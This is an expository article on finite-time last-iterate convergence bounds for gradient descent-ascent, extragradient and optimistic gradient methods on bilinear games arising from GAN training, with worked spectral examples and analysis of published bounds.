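# How fast gradient methods for training GANs converge on bilinear games: finite-time bounds on the last iterate

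## GAN training as a game and its bilinear model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns to produce new samples, most often images, resembling those in a data set. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, and the discriminator scores how real a sample looks. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator's parameters to make them harder to separate. Each network's loss depends on the other's parameters, so the pair can circle the solution without converging to it. Whether and how quickly a gradient method converges is therefore a question about algorithms for two-player games. Much of the theory concerns the bilinear game, the simplest game that shows this cycling, in which one player picks x to minimise x'Ay and the other picks y to maximise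 it.

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the original game. Their discriminator D returns the probability that a sample x came from the data, their generator G maps noise z to a sample, and the two play

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

If the players could choose any functions, this game would have a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator, unable to do better than chance, returns 1/2 everywhere. In practice the players choose network parameters, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their convergence proof does not apply to that case.

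Diffusion models, which build an image over many denoising steps, have since overtaken GANs in image generation. Industry still uses GANs where an image must be generated in a single pass, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Adversarial training can also distil slower models into one-step generators, as in *ROAD* (2026).

### From the GAN objective to x'Ay

The bilinear game comes most directly from a variant of the GAN objective. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) argued in *Wasserstein GAN* that the original game can leave the generator without a useful gradient. In their example, real data are spread uniformly along a vertical line and generated data along a parallel line at horizontal distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original generator minimises when its discriminator is optimal, equals log 2 for every θ other than zero, so its gradient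 there is zero and can't be used to move the lines together. The earth-mover distance (the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other) equals |θ|, so following its gradient downhill brings the lines closer whenever θ is not zero.

A duality theorem turns the earth-mover distance into a game. The distance equals the largest value of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] over all functions D that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their output never changes faster than their input. With parameters w for the discriminator and θ for the generator, the Wasserstein GAN objective is

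min over θ, max over w of E[D_w(x)] − E[D_w(G_θ(z))].

Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every discriminator weight to a small interval after each update to keep D_w roughly Lipschitz, though they called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint.

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, reduced this objective to a problem that fits on one line. Let the data follow a normal distribution with unknown mean v and identity covariance, and let the noise z follow the same distribution with mean zero. The generator only has to shift the noise by the right amount, so G(z) = z + θ. The discriminator is linear, D(x) = w'x. Then E[D(x)] = w'v and E[D(G(z))] = w'θ, and the objective becomes

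min over θ, max over w of w'(v − θ).

The only solution is θ = v and w = 0: the generator has found the mean, and the discriminator has nothing left to detect. Renaming the variables as x = θ − v and y = −w gives x'y, a bilinear game whose matrix A is the identity. A discriminator that reads the data through a fixed matrix M, so that D(x) = w'Mx, gives x'M'y instead, and other matrices enter in this way. (From here on, x and y are the two players' parameters, and z = (x, y) is the pair.)

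The reduction drops the Lipschitz constraint. Without it, the inner maximum is infinite unless θ = v, but the solution is the same. The reduction also assumes exact expectations instead of minibatch averages.

Other small GANs are also bilinear or behave similarly near a solution. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a "Dirac-GAN" in which every data point is 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by ψ. With the Wasserstein loss, the objective is ψθ. With the original GAN's loss, it is a curved function of ψθ, but the gradients rotate in the same way near the solution. *Interaction Matters* (Liang and Stokes, 2019) gives a more general reason to study the bilinear game. If a smooth two-player game is expanded to second order around a solution where neither player's own loss has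 appreciable curvature, the only second-order term left is the one that couples the players, and that term is bilinear. The bilinear game therefore describes a GAN's local behaviour at the kind of solution where plain gradient steps are least stable, though not at every solution.

### Saddle points, the gradient field and singular values

The general bilinear game has linear terms as well: f(x, y) = x'Ay + b'x + c'y. A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) that neither player can improve on alone,

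f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

The saddle points of this game are the solutions of Ay + b = 0 and A'x + c = 0. When A is invertible, there is exactly one saddle point. Zhang and Yu (2019) point out in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* that shifting x and y moves it to the origin and removes the linear terms. The distance from z to the solution is then the length of z.

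The gradient field F(z) stacks the gradient in x on top of minus the gradient in y. For x'Ay, F(z) = (Ay, −A'x) = Jz, where J has A in its upper right block, −A' in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere. J is skew-symmetric (J' = −J), so z'Jz = 0 for every z. The field is therefore always at right angles to the line joining the current point to the solution, and players who follow it move around the solution rather than towards it.

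The singular value decomposition writes A as a sum of terms σuv', where the vectors u are orthonormal and so are the vectors v. This splits the game into independent two-dimensional games σab, one for each singular value σ, with a = u'x and b = v'y. The condition number κ, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how unequal the speeds of these games are.

### Why simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards

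Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is the obvious training method: x takes a step of size η down its gradient while y takes a step of size η up its own. When both players move at once, the update is z ← z − ηJz. Within one of the small games,

a_new = a − ησb, b_new = b + ησa.

Square both and add. The cross terms −2ησab and +2ησab cancel, and what remains is

a_new² + b_new² = (1 + η²σ²)(a² + b²).

Each step thus multiplies the distance along a singular direction with singular value σ by exactly √(1 + η²σ²) and rotates the point by arctan(ησ). The factor exceeds 1 for every nonzero η. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) state the identity for σ = 1 in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, and Mescheder and colleagues obtain the same growth factor from the eigenvalues of the Dirac-GAN update.

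With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps, the parameters have circled the solution nearly 16 times and are 1.01^500, or about 145, times as far from it as they began. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't reverse it. With η = 0.01 and ten times as many steps, the distance still grows by a factor of 1.65. Shrinking η during training can keep the product of the factors bounded, but the distance can't decrease while every factor is above 1.

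The Gaussian example shows where the overshoot comes from. There the updates read

w_new = w + η(v − θ), θ_new = θ + ηw.

The discriminator's w accumulates the generator's past errors. By the time θ reaches v, w is large, so θ overshoots. The errors then change sign and start to reduce w, but too late to prevent the overshoot. Daskalakis and colleagues simulated this game with v = (3, 4) and saw a closed cycle around the solution rather than an outward spiral, but they had clipped the discriminator's weights at 10, which keeps the orbit bounded. Adding a gradient penalty, Nesterov momentum or extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle but did not remove it.

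If y responds to the new x instead of the old one, the iterates stay bounded but still do not converge. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) shows that GDA does not converge on any bilinear problem unless its step sizes change over time, differ between the two players, and are sometimes negative.

### The average iterate and the last iterate

A classical remedy for cycling in game theory is to output the average of all the iterates instead of the last one. When the iterates orbit the solution, the centre of the orbit is near the solution, so the average can converge even when the iterates do not.

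The proof covers every convex-concave game, meaning one where f is convex in x and concave in y. Take any fixed comparison point (x, y). Convexity and concavity give, at each step t,

f(x_t, y) − f(x, y_t) ≤ F(z_t)'(z_t − z).

The right-hand side is, to first order, the two players' combined regret at that step, meaning what they lost by not playing the comparison point. Suppose the parameters stay in a bounded set of diameter R and the gradients have length at most B. Expanding the squared distance from z_t to z over T steps of GDA shows that the regrets sum to at most R²/(2η) + ηTB²/2. Choosing η = R/(B√T) and dividing by T leaves an average regret of at most RB/√T. By convexity again, the average of f(x_t, y) is at least f evaluated at the average x, and the average of f(x, y_t) is at most f evaluated at the average y. The averaged pair is therefore an approximate saddle point, because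 the two players' gains from switching to any other parameters in the set total at most RB/√T. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in zero-sum games whose players choose probabilities, the largest such total exactly equals the players' total regret divided by T.

The bounded set matters. On an unconstrained bilinear game, adding up T steps of GDA gives an identity for the average z̄ of the first T iterates, starting from z_0:

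Jz̄ = (z_0 − z_T)/(ηT).

Along a singular direction σ, the average is therefore at distance |z_0 − z_T|/(ησT) from the solution. In the case above, with η = 0.1, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, that is about 1.44 times the starting distance, so the average is worse than the initial guess. Gidel and colleagues prove that the average of simultaneous GDA also eventually diverges with any constant step. If the step is instead tuned to the length of the run, η = 1/√1000, the iterates' distance from the solution grows by a factor of only 1.65, and the average's distance is at most 8.4% of the starting distance. Better methods make averaging faster and less sensitive to the step size. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) proves that the gap of the average shrinks like 1/T for two modified forms of GDA, without confining the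 iterates to a bounded set, because they stay bounded anyway.

None of this carries over to network weights, because the last step requires the loss at an average to be no worse than the average loss. For example, suppose a "network" with two weights multiplies its input by W2·W1, and the right multiplier is 1. The pairs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are both perfect, but their average, (5.05, 5.05), multiplies the input by 25.5. The error grows without limit as 10 is replaced by larger numbers and 0.1 by their reciprocals. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the loss on the straight line between two solutions can also be arbitrarily high in deeper networks whose last two layers allow this kind of rescaling. Averaging can also fail when two networks have their neurons in different orders, since reordering neurons changes the weights but not the function.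 *BUMP* (2026) therefore distinguishes "naïve" pairs of trained networks from pairs whose neurons have first been permuted into alignment, between which the loss can stay low along the whole line.

Daskalakis and colleagues call averaging prohibitive for this reason, and Shugart and Altschuler describe averaged GAN iterates as "nonsensical models". This overstates the problem in practice, where averaging the weights along a single training run often helps; successive iterates lie much closer together than two unrelated solutions. The objection is right about the theory, however, since Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, knew of few if any guarantees for averages when the players are neural networks. They also observed that the last iterates typically perform reasonably well.

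This is why the last iterate, the parameters that training ends with, is of interest. A guarantee for it has to hold at every step T, without advance knowledge of when training will stop. Otherwise, as Cai and colleagues note, one could run any averaging method for T − 1 steps, jump to the average at step T, and call the result a last iterate. They also show how to turn the averages of an underlying method into last iterates in games with linear payoffs. The players move to the running average at every step, and linearity lets each of them recover, by subtraction, the gradient at the underlying method's own iterate. This does not work for network weights because networks lack the required linearity.

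*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes research gradually shifting from averages to last iterates, and says the best attainable rate is "not yet fully understood" even for bilinear zero-sum games. That remark comes from work on learning in games, where players usually choose probabilities. But for unconstrained games with an invertible matrix and exact gradients, the order of the optimal convergence rate is known.

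### A running example

We will compare the methods on a small game where A is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, so κ = 10. The task is to cut the distance to the solution by a factor of one million. In GAN terms, the generator must learn two means, and the discriminator receives the second coordinate of the data at a tenth of its true scale. For each method, we count the gradient calls it makes, where one call is one evaluation of F.

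The difficulty is that the two directions move at very different rates. Under simultaneous GDA with η = 0.1, the first pair of parameters turns through about 0.1 radians per step and the second through about 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the first pair's distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 145, while the second's grows by only 5%. A step size small enough for the first direction leaves the second barely moving, and every method has to deal with this. Averaging handles it poorly. With η = 1/√T, the identity above bounds the average's distance by roughly 20/√T times the starting distance, almost all of it due to the weaker direction. That bound does not fall to one millionth of the starting distance until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴.

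## What a convergence rate asserts: asymptotic and finite-time statements

To compare methods on the running example, we need a step count for each, which many published rates do not give. The word "rate" covers claims of different strength. On a bilinear game, the differences between these claims depend on how the powers of one matrix behave.

### Methods as linear iterations

With the solution at the origin, F(z) = Jz. A method with fixed coefficients that uses only the current point therefore computes z_{t+1} = Mz_t for some matrix M. Simultaneous GDA has M = I − ηJ. Extragradient takes a trial step from z to z − ηJz, then updates z using the gradient at the trial point, so M = I − ηJ + η²J².

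After t steps, z_t = M^t z_0. The largest factor by which t steps can multiply the distance to the solution is exactly ‖M^t‖, the largest singular value of M^t. Every convergence rate is an estimate of this worst-case factor.

The optimistic gradient method also uses the previous gradient: z_{t+1} = z_t − 2ηJz_t + ηJz_{t−1}. The next point depends linearly on the stacked vector (z_t, z_{t−1}). The matrix that updates this vector has block rows (I − 2ηJ, ηJ) and (I, 0). Azizian, Scieur and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Smooth Games by Manipulating Spectral Shapes*, call this stacking "system augmentation". It turns any method that uses a fixed number of past iterates into a one-step linear iteration on a longer vector.

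### Four claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that z_t tends to the solution from every starting point, at an unstated speed. An asymptotic exponent r adds a speed, but only for large t. It means that ‖M^t‖^(1/t) tends to r. It does not specify how many steps must pass before r describes the error well.

A finite-time bound holds at every step. Some finite-time bounds guarantee only that the iterates reach a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on η. Daskalakis and colleagues proved such a bound for the optimistic gradient. As Liang and Stokes summarise it, coming within ε of the solution takes a step size of order ε² and about ε^(−4) log(1/ε) steps, times a polynomial in κ. For ε = 10^(−6), the factor ε^(−4) alone is 10^24. Liang and Stokes showed that the optimistic gradient with a fixed step size converges to the solution itself, so the limitation was in the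 proof, not in the method.

The strongest claim is a finite-time bound on the distance to the solution, ‖z_t‖ ≤ Cρ^t‖z_0‖ for every t, with explicit values of C and ρ. It guarantees that the distance has shrunk by a factor of at least a million after ln(10⁶C)/ln(1/ρ) steps.

For a fixed matrix M, asymptotic convergence also implies a finite-time bound. The spectral radius ρ(M) is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of M, and the powers of M tend to zero exactly when ρ(M) < 1, a standard fact that *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) uses as its convergence criterion. *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2025) recalls that for every δ > 0 there is a norm in which M multiplies the length of every vector by at most ρ(M) + δ. Converting back to the ordinary norm introduces a constant C, so ‖M^t‖ ≤ C(ρ(M) + δ)^t. The same work extends the bound to matrices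 that change from step to step and converge to M, as they would if the step size converged during training. Turning the exponent into a useful finite-time bound therefore requires the value of C.

### Gelfand's formula

The exponent of a linear iteration is its spectral radius, by Gelfand's formula:

ρ(M) = lim ‖M^t‖^(1/t) as t → ∞.

Kozyakin (2008), in *On accuracy of approximation of the spectral radius by the Gelfand formula*, traces the formula to a 1941 paper by Gelfand and notes an equivalent form, in which ρ(M) is the infimum of ‖M^t‖^(1/t) over all t ≥ 1. It follows that ‖M^t‖ ≥ ρ(M)^t at every step. Treating ρ(M)^t as a bound therefore never overestimates the worst-case error and may badly underestimate it.

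The t-th root makes this possible. If ‖M^t‖ equals t·ρ^t, or 1,000·ρ^t, its t-th root still tends to ρ. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) infers from Gelfand's formula that the error is "of order" ρ^t. That inference is too strong for a general matrix, but the conclusion the paper draws from it, exponential convergence, is correct.

### Normal matrices: the exponent is already a bound

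A real matrix is normal if MM' = M'M, or equivalently if it has an orthonormal basis of (possibly complex) eigenvectors. Expand z_0 in that basis with coefficients c_i. Each step multiplies c_i by its eigenvalue λ_i, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖z_t‖² = Σ |λ_i|^(2t) |c_i|² ≤ ρ(M)^(2t) ‖z_0‖².

So ‖M^t‖ = ρ(M)^t exactly, and the spectral radius is a finite-time bound with C = 1.

Because J is skew-symmetric, it is normal, and so is every polynomial in J. Simultaneous GDA has eigenvalues 1 ± iησ, whose absolute value √(1 + η²σ²) is the growth factor found earlier. Extragradient has eigenvalues 1 − η²σ² ± iησ, so each step multiplies the size of the error along a singular direction by exactly √(1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴). Its exponent can therefore be used to count steps without further proof. Liang and Stokes obtain constant 1 for three one-step methods by bounding the singular values of M directly,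 which avoids complex eigenvalues.

### Non-normal matrices: a worked example

Let M be the 2×2 matrix with 0.9 in both diagonal entries, 1 above the diagonal and 0 below. Its only eigenvalue is 0.9, with a single eigenvector direction. M^t has 0.9^t on the diagonal and t·0.9^(t−1) above it. The entry above the diagonal grows at first, then shrinks once the decay of 0.9^(t−1) outweighs the growth of t.

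| t | 0.9^t | ‖M^t‖ | ‖M^t‖^(1/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.53 | 1.530 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 3.91 | 1.164 |
| 35 | 0.0250 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.0000266 | 0.00295 | 0.943 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10^(−46) | 1.9 × 10^(−43) | 0.906 |

The worst-case error nearly quadruples by step 9 and does not fall below its starting value until step 35. At step 100 it is about 111 times 0.9^100. If the error shrank by a factor of 0.9 at every step, it would fall a millionfold after 132 steps, but in the worst case this takes 182. The last column converges to 0.9, by Gelfand's formula, but is still visibly above 0.9 after 1,000 steps.

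No constant C makes ‖M^t‖ ≤ C·0.9^t true for all t, since the ratio ‖M^t‖/0.9^t grows like t/0.9, but such a constant does exist for a slightly slower rate, 0.9 + δ. Measuring the second coordinate in units of δ turns the 1 above the diagonal into δ, so in the new units M multiplies lengths by at most 0.9 + δ. Changing back to the original units multiplies the bound by 1/δ. For δ = 0.01, this gives ‖M^t‖ ≤ 100·0.91^t, though the smallest constant that works at this rate is 37. At a rate of 0.95, a constant of 7.6 is enough. A bound with a faster rate thus needs a larger constant, and quoting the rate without the constant hides this tradeoff.

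The error can also grow at first when the eigenvalues are distinct. If the lower 0.9 becomes 0.89, M has two eigenvectors, but they are only 0.01 radians apart. Some starting points are sums of large multiples of these eigenvectors that nearly cancel. The component with the smaller eigenvalue shrinks faster, so the two stop cancelling and the error grows. Its ratio to 0.9^t now levels off near 100 instead of increasing forever. We call the largest such ratio the transient constant.

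General theory does not give a usable value for the constant, so a good one has to come from the structure of the method. Kozyakin derived explicit estimates of how fast ‖M^t‖^(1/t) approaches its limit, using only the dimension and the norms of a few powers of M. For the matrix above at t = 100, these estimates bound the error by about 10^16 · 0.9^t, while the correct factor is 111. Kozyakin describes them as mainly of theoretical interest.

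### Methods that use past steps

Stacked matrices are generally not normal, so their norm can exceed their spectral radius. The simplest example is the optimistic gradient with η = 0, which leaves the iterate unchanged. In each coordinate, its stacked matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and 0 but norm √2. The eigenvalues of a stacked matrix therefore give an asymptotic exponent, but a finite-time bound needs an extra argument.

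Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021), in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*, worked out the transient for minimisation methods with momentum, which add a multiple of the last displacement to each step. On a quadratic function, such a method splits into two-by-two stacked matrices. They show that the iterate at step t is at most

√((t − 1)²ρ^(2t) + t²ρ^(2t−2))

times the length of the stacked starting vector, with equality for the worst start when the two eigenvalues coincide. Tuning for the best exponent produces exactly that coincidence. The error then peaks at a height proportional to the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures. The start matters too. Nesterov's accelerated method never moves further out than it began if its two starting points are equal, whereas Polyak's heavy-ball method still does.

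This carries over to games because Azizian and colleagues apply the heavy-ball method to the field J'Jz, which they compute with two gradient calls. The curvatures are now the squared singular values of A, so their ratio is κ² and the peak is proportional to κ. The tuned exponent per iteration is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Azizian and colleagues also state a general lemma that the error is of order (ρ* + ε)^t for any ρ* at least as large as the spectral radius, with ε = 0 if the method is linear. The bound without ε holds when ρ* is strictly larger than the spectral radius, but it may not hold when the two are equal. The tuned heavy-ball method is a counterexample because its repeated eigenvalues add a factor of t to the error.

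On the running example, κ = 10 and the exponent is 9/11, which gives an estimate of 69 iterations for a millionfold reduction. If the two starting points are equal, the worst-case distance first grows 3.7-fold and the reduction takes 95 iterations, so the estimate from the exponent alone is more than a quarter too low.

For the optimistic gradient, Liang and Stokes supply the extra argument by factoring the two-step recursion. They find two matrices with R₁ + R₂ = I − 2ηJ and R₁R₂ = −ηJ, and deduce that

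(R₁ − R₂)z_t = R₁^t(z_1 − R₂z_0) − R₂^t(z_1 − R₁z_0).

R₁ and R₂ are functions of J and therefore normal at the chosen step size, so their powers have no transient. The only extra factor comes from dividing by R₁ − R₂. With η = 1/(2√2σmax), this factor is at most √2, and the final constant is 4√2, or about 5.7. At ησ = 1/2, R₁ and R₂ would agree along the corresponding singular direction, so the division would be impossible and a factor of t would appear.

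### The Schur test

Zhang and Yu use a test that avoids computing eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a stacked matrix are the roots of its characteristic polynomial, which for a bilinear game factors into one low-degree polynomial per singular value. A 1917 theorem of Schur turns the condition "all roots lie strictly inside the unit circle" into inequalities between the coefficients. For a quadratic λ² + aλ + b, the inequalities are b < 1 and |a| < 1 + b.

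Simultaneous GDA has the polynomial λ² − 2λ + 1 + η²σ². Here b > 1, so it fails at every step size. Extragradient has

λ² − 2(1 − η²σ²)λ + 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴.

The condition b < 1 becomes ησ < 1, which implies the other inequality. So extragradient converges exactly when η < 1/σmax. The optimistic gradient leads to a quartic, whose three inequalities reduce to ησ < 1/√3.

Zhang and Yu can also use the test to find exponents. The roots of p(λ) lie within a circle of radius r exactly when p(rλ) passes the test, so they can search for the smallest such r by bisection. The test gives necessary and sufficient conditions for convergence, which direct bounds on norms rarely do.

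The test misses everything that the eigenvalues don't capture. The worked matrix above and 0.9 times the identity have the same characteristic polynomial, (λ − 0.9)², so both pass with the same exponent. Yet the powers of the worked matrix grow nearly fourfold before they decay, while those of 0.9 times the identity never grow.

Unequal step sizes show the same gap in an actual method. Zhang and Yu point out that multiplying x's step size by a number and dividing y's by it leaves the polynomial unchanged, so they assume equal steps. This assumption doesn't affect the exponent, but it can change the distance. Suppose extragradient runs on the game xy from x = 0, y = 1, with step sizes of 1 for x and 0.01 for y. The exponent is about 0.995, the same as with both steps at 0.1. With equal steps the distance falls at every step. With the unequal steps the path is a long ellipse, and after 15 steps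 the parameters are 9.3 times as far from the solution as they were at the start. On such a path the ratio ‖z_t‖/‖z_{t−1}‖, whose limit Zhang and Yu take as the definition of the exponent, oscillates forever, although the t-th root in Gelfand's formula still has a limit.

### Constants for all games and constants for one game

The bound holds with the same constant, 4√2, for every invertible matrix A of any size, and it depends on κ only through ρ. With such a bound, one can compute the number of steps needed in advance from σmax and σmin. Many theorems give less information. For example, *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) gives its rates on bilinear games in O-notation, which means that some constant exists but doesn't specify its value.

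A large constant C can be a minor defect. It adds ln C/ln(1/ρ) steps, which is roughly κ² ln C/c when ρ is close to 1 − c/κ². When κ = 10, for example, a constant equal to κ would increase the number of steps needed for a millionfold reduction by only 17%. A constant of unknown size is a more serious problem because it could be exponential in the dimension.

Li and Huang (2026) give a recent example in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, for games whose players choose probabilities. In regret matching, players favour the actions they most regret not having played. Li and Huang prove that, near a unique equilibrium and under a condition on the step size, the error of one such algorithm is at most C_ε(ρ* + ε)^t for every ε > 0. Here ρ* is the largest value of √(1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴) over the nonzero singular values σ of a centred payoff matrix. The same expression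 appears in the bound for unconstrained extragradient, which holds from the first step with C = 1. The regret matching bound holds only once the iterates are close to equilibrium, and C_ε depends on the game.

In Li and Huang's experiments on random games, the median ratio of the predicted rate to the measured one was 1.000. Even an exponent this accurate does not bound the number of iterations training will take. Some dependence on the game is unavoidable for algorithms that retain all past regrets, because a lower bound cited by Li and Huang shows that these algorithms have no last-iterate rate that holds uniformly over games.

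### Measures of error

Rates also differ in what they measure. The distance to the solution is the most direct choice, but nobody can compute it during training without knowing the solution. The norm of the gradient field is computable, and on an invertible bilinear game it satisfies

σmin‖z‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖ ≤ σmax‖z‖.

Converting a bound on the error into a bound on the gradient norm, or the reverse, therefore multiplies the constant by at most κ and leaves the exponent unchanged. For one-step methods built from J, the constant doesn't change either, because M commutes with J and so F(z_t) = M^tF(z_0). Even so, the error can be much larger than the gradient. In the running example, an error of 1 in the weak direction produces a gradient of only 0.1.

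Some papers bound the squared distance, as Gidel and colleagues do in their work on momentum. Gidel and colleagues also measure from the nearest solution, which matters when A is singular and there are many solutions. A factor of 1 − 1/(4κ²) per step for the squared distance is about 1 − 1/(8κ²) for the distance, so the constants differ by a factor of two even though the speed is the same. The value of the game, x'Ay, can't replace these distances as a measure of convergence, since it is zero whenever x = 0, however far y is from its solution.

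Game theorists usually prefer the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best response:

gap(x, y) = max over y* of x'Ay* − min over x* of x*'Ay.

When the players choose probabilities, the gap is finite, and Li and Huang show that it shrinks at the same rate as the distance. In the unconstrained game, the gap is useless. If A'x is not zero, the maximum is infinite because y* can move arbitrarily far along A'x. If Ay is not zero, the minimum is minus infinity. So when A is invertible, the gap is infinite everywhere except at the solution, where it is zero.

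Restricting both players' deviations to a ball of radius R around the solution fixes the definition. The gap then equals R(‖A'x‖ + ‖Ay‖), which lies between R‖F(z)‖ and √2·R‖F(z)‖, so it is equivalent to the gradient norm up to a factor of √2 and an arbitrary choice of R.

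## The optimistic gradient method

Each step of simultaneous GDA moves along the tangent to a circle around the solution, so it ends slightly further out than it began. The optimistic gradient method corrects the step with a gradient it has already computed:

z_{t+1} = z_t − 2ηF(z_t) + ηF(z_{t−1}).

The optimistic gradient method adds an extra step of −η[F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1})] to each GDA step. On a bilinear game, the difference in brackets equals J(z_t − z_{t−1}). The previous step was roughly −ηJz_t, so the extra step is roughly η²J²z_t. Along a singular direction, J² multiplies by −σ², so the extra step points straight at the solution. It reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about 2η²σ², while the GDA step increases it by η²σ², for a net reduction of about η²σ² per step.

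In the Gaussian GAN, the discriminator's step is now proportional to 2(v − θ_t) − (v − θ_{t−1}). As θ approaches v, the error v − θ shrinks, so this combination is smaller than the current error and the discriminator reverses direction before the generator reaches the mean. In the simulation by Daskalakis and colleagues with v = (3, 4), the generator converged to v.

### Two origins

Popov published the method in 1980 as a cheaper relative of extragradient, which needs two gradient calls per step. His scheme evaluates gradients only at the trial points w:

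w_t = z_t − ηF(w_{t−1}), z_{t+1} = z_t − ηF(w_t).

Eliminating z gives w_{t+1} = w_t − 2ηF(w_t) + ηF(w_{t−1}), so the trial points follow the optimistic update exactly. *Stochastic Moving Anchor Algorithms and a Popov's Scheme with Moving Anchor* (2025) notes the same equivalence. Each step makes one new gradient call.

Daskalakis and colleagues brought the method to GANs from online learning, where Rakhlin and Sridharan had studied it as optimistic mirror descent. A player who knew the next gradient could keep its total regret below a constant. An optimistic player predicts that gradient as M_{t+1} and steps along the current gradient plus M_{t+1} − M_t. Predicting that the next gradient will equal the current one gives the update above. The prediction is accurate when the opponent moves slowly, for example because it also takes small gradient steps.

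### One singular value

The exact speed follows from a quadratic equation. In the small game σab, write the pair as one complex number c = a + ib and let s = ησ. A GDA step multiplies c by 1 + is, and the optimistic update becomes

c_{t+1} = (1 + 2is)c_t − is·c_{t−1}.

Solutions of the form λ^t require

λ² − (1 + 2is)λ + is = 0, so λ = ½(1 + 2is ± √(1 − 4s²)).

Multiplying this quadratic by its complex conjugate gives the quartic that Zhang and Yu test with Schur's theorem.

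For s ≤ 1/2 the square root is real, and the larger root satisfies

|λ|² = ½(1 + √(1 − 4s²)) = 1 − s² − s⁴ − …

This confirms the estimate of η²σ² per step. When s is small, the smaller root has absolute value about s, so its contribution becomes negligible within a few steps.

For s > 1/2 the square root is imaginary, and the larger root satisfies |λ|² = ¼[1 + (2s + √(4s² − 1))²]. This is below 1 exactly when 2s + √(4s² − 1) < √3, which simplifies to s < 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, the stability threshold from the Schur test. The smallest possible convergence factor for a single direction is 1/√2, at s = 1/2, where the two roots coincide.

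The sign of η does not affect convergence, because replacing s by −s conjugates the equation and leaves |λ| unchanged. This explains why the method can converge with a negative learning rate, as Anagnostides and Penna (2020) observed in *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections*. Both players then step in the direction that increases their own loss, yet they reach the saddle point. Convergence on a bilinear game therefore shows that a method finds a zero of F, but it is little evidence of whether the method would converge to a minimum rather than a maximum when the players' own losses have curvature.

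### The 2018 theorem

Daskalakis and colleagues proved a weaker result under several assumptions. They scale A so that σmax ≤ 1. They start x_0 in the column space of A and y_0 in the column space of A', and set the fictitious earlier points to x_{−1} = 2x_0 and y_{−1} = 2y_0, so that the first step leaves the parameters where they are. The step size must satisfy η < σmin⁴/3, where σmin is the smallest nonzero singular value. With Δ_t = ‖F(z_t)‖², they show that for t ≥ 3

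Δ_t ≤ (1 − η²σmin⁴)Δ_{t−1} + 16η³Δ_0.

The last term does not shrink as t grows. Iterating the inequality lowers the bound only to 16ηΔ_0/σmin⁴, so the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution with radius proportional to √η. At the largest permitted step size, this guarantee is useless because 16η/σmin⁴ equals 16/3, which makes the bound larger than the starting value.

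Reducing the gradient norm by a factor ε therefore requires a step size of order ε²σmin⁴. The contraction per step, η²σmin⁴, is of order ε⁴σmin¹², so the number of steps is of order ε^(−4) log(1/ε)/σmin¹². When σmax = 1, the factor 1/σmin¹² equals κ¹². In the running example, reducing the gradient norm by a factor of a million requires η ≈ 3 × 10^(−18) and about 3 × 10⁴⁰ steps.

The loss comes from measuring the third-order error against the starting value Δ_0, although the true error at step t shrinks along with the iterates because the recursion is linear. Anagnostides and Penna also object to the special starting points as "an unnatural restriction for a linear dynamical system", and their closed-form solution gives convergence from any starting point.

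### Liang and Stokes's bound

Liang and Stokes assume that A is square and invertible and fix η = 1/(2√2σmax), whatever the target accuracy. If z_0 and z_1 both lie within r of the solution, every iterate is within ε of it after

16κ² ln(4√2 r/ε)

steps. Their proof uses the factorisation from the previous section, which writes (R₁ − R₂)z_t as a difference of two terms, one multiplied by R₁^t and the other by R₂^t. These matrices are the two roots λ in matrix form:

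R₁, R₂ = ½[I − 2ηJ ± (I + 4η²J²)^(1/2)].

They bound the two terms through the singular values of R₁ and R₂. Those of R₁ are the numbers |λ| found above. Since √(1 − u) ≤ 1 − u/2, each satisfies |λ|² ≤ 1 − η²σ², and the weakest direction gives ‖R₁‖² ≤ 1 − 1/(8κ²). The same calculation gives ‖R₂‖² ≤ 1/2. Both powers act on vectors of length at most 2r, so the difference is at most

2r[(1 − 1/(8κ²))^(t/2) + (1/2)^(t/2)].

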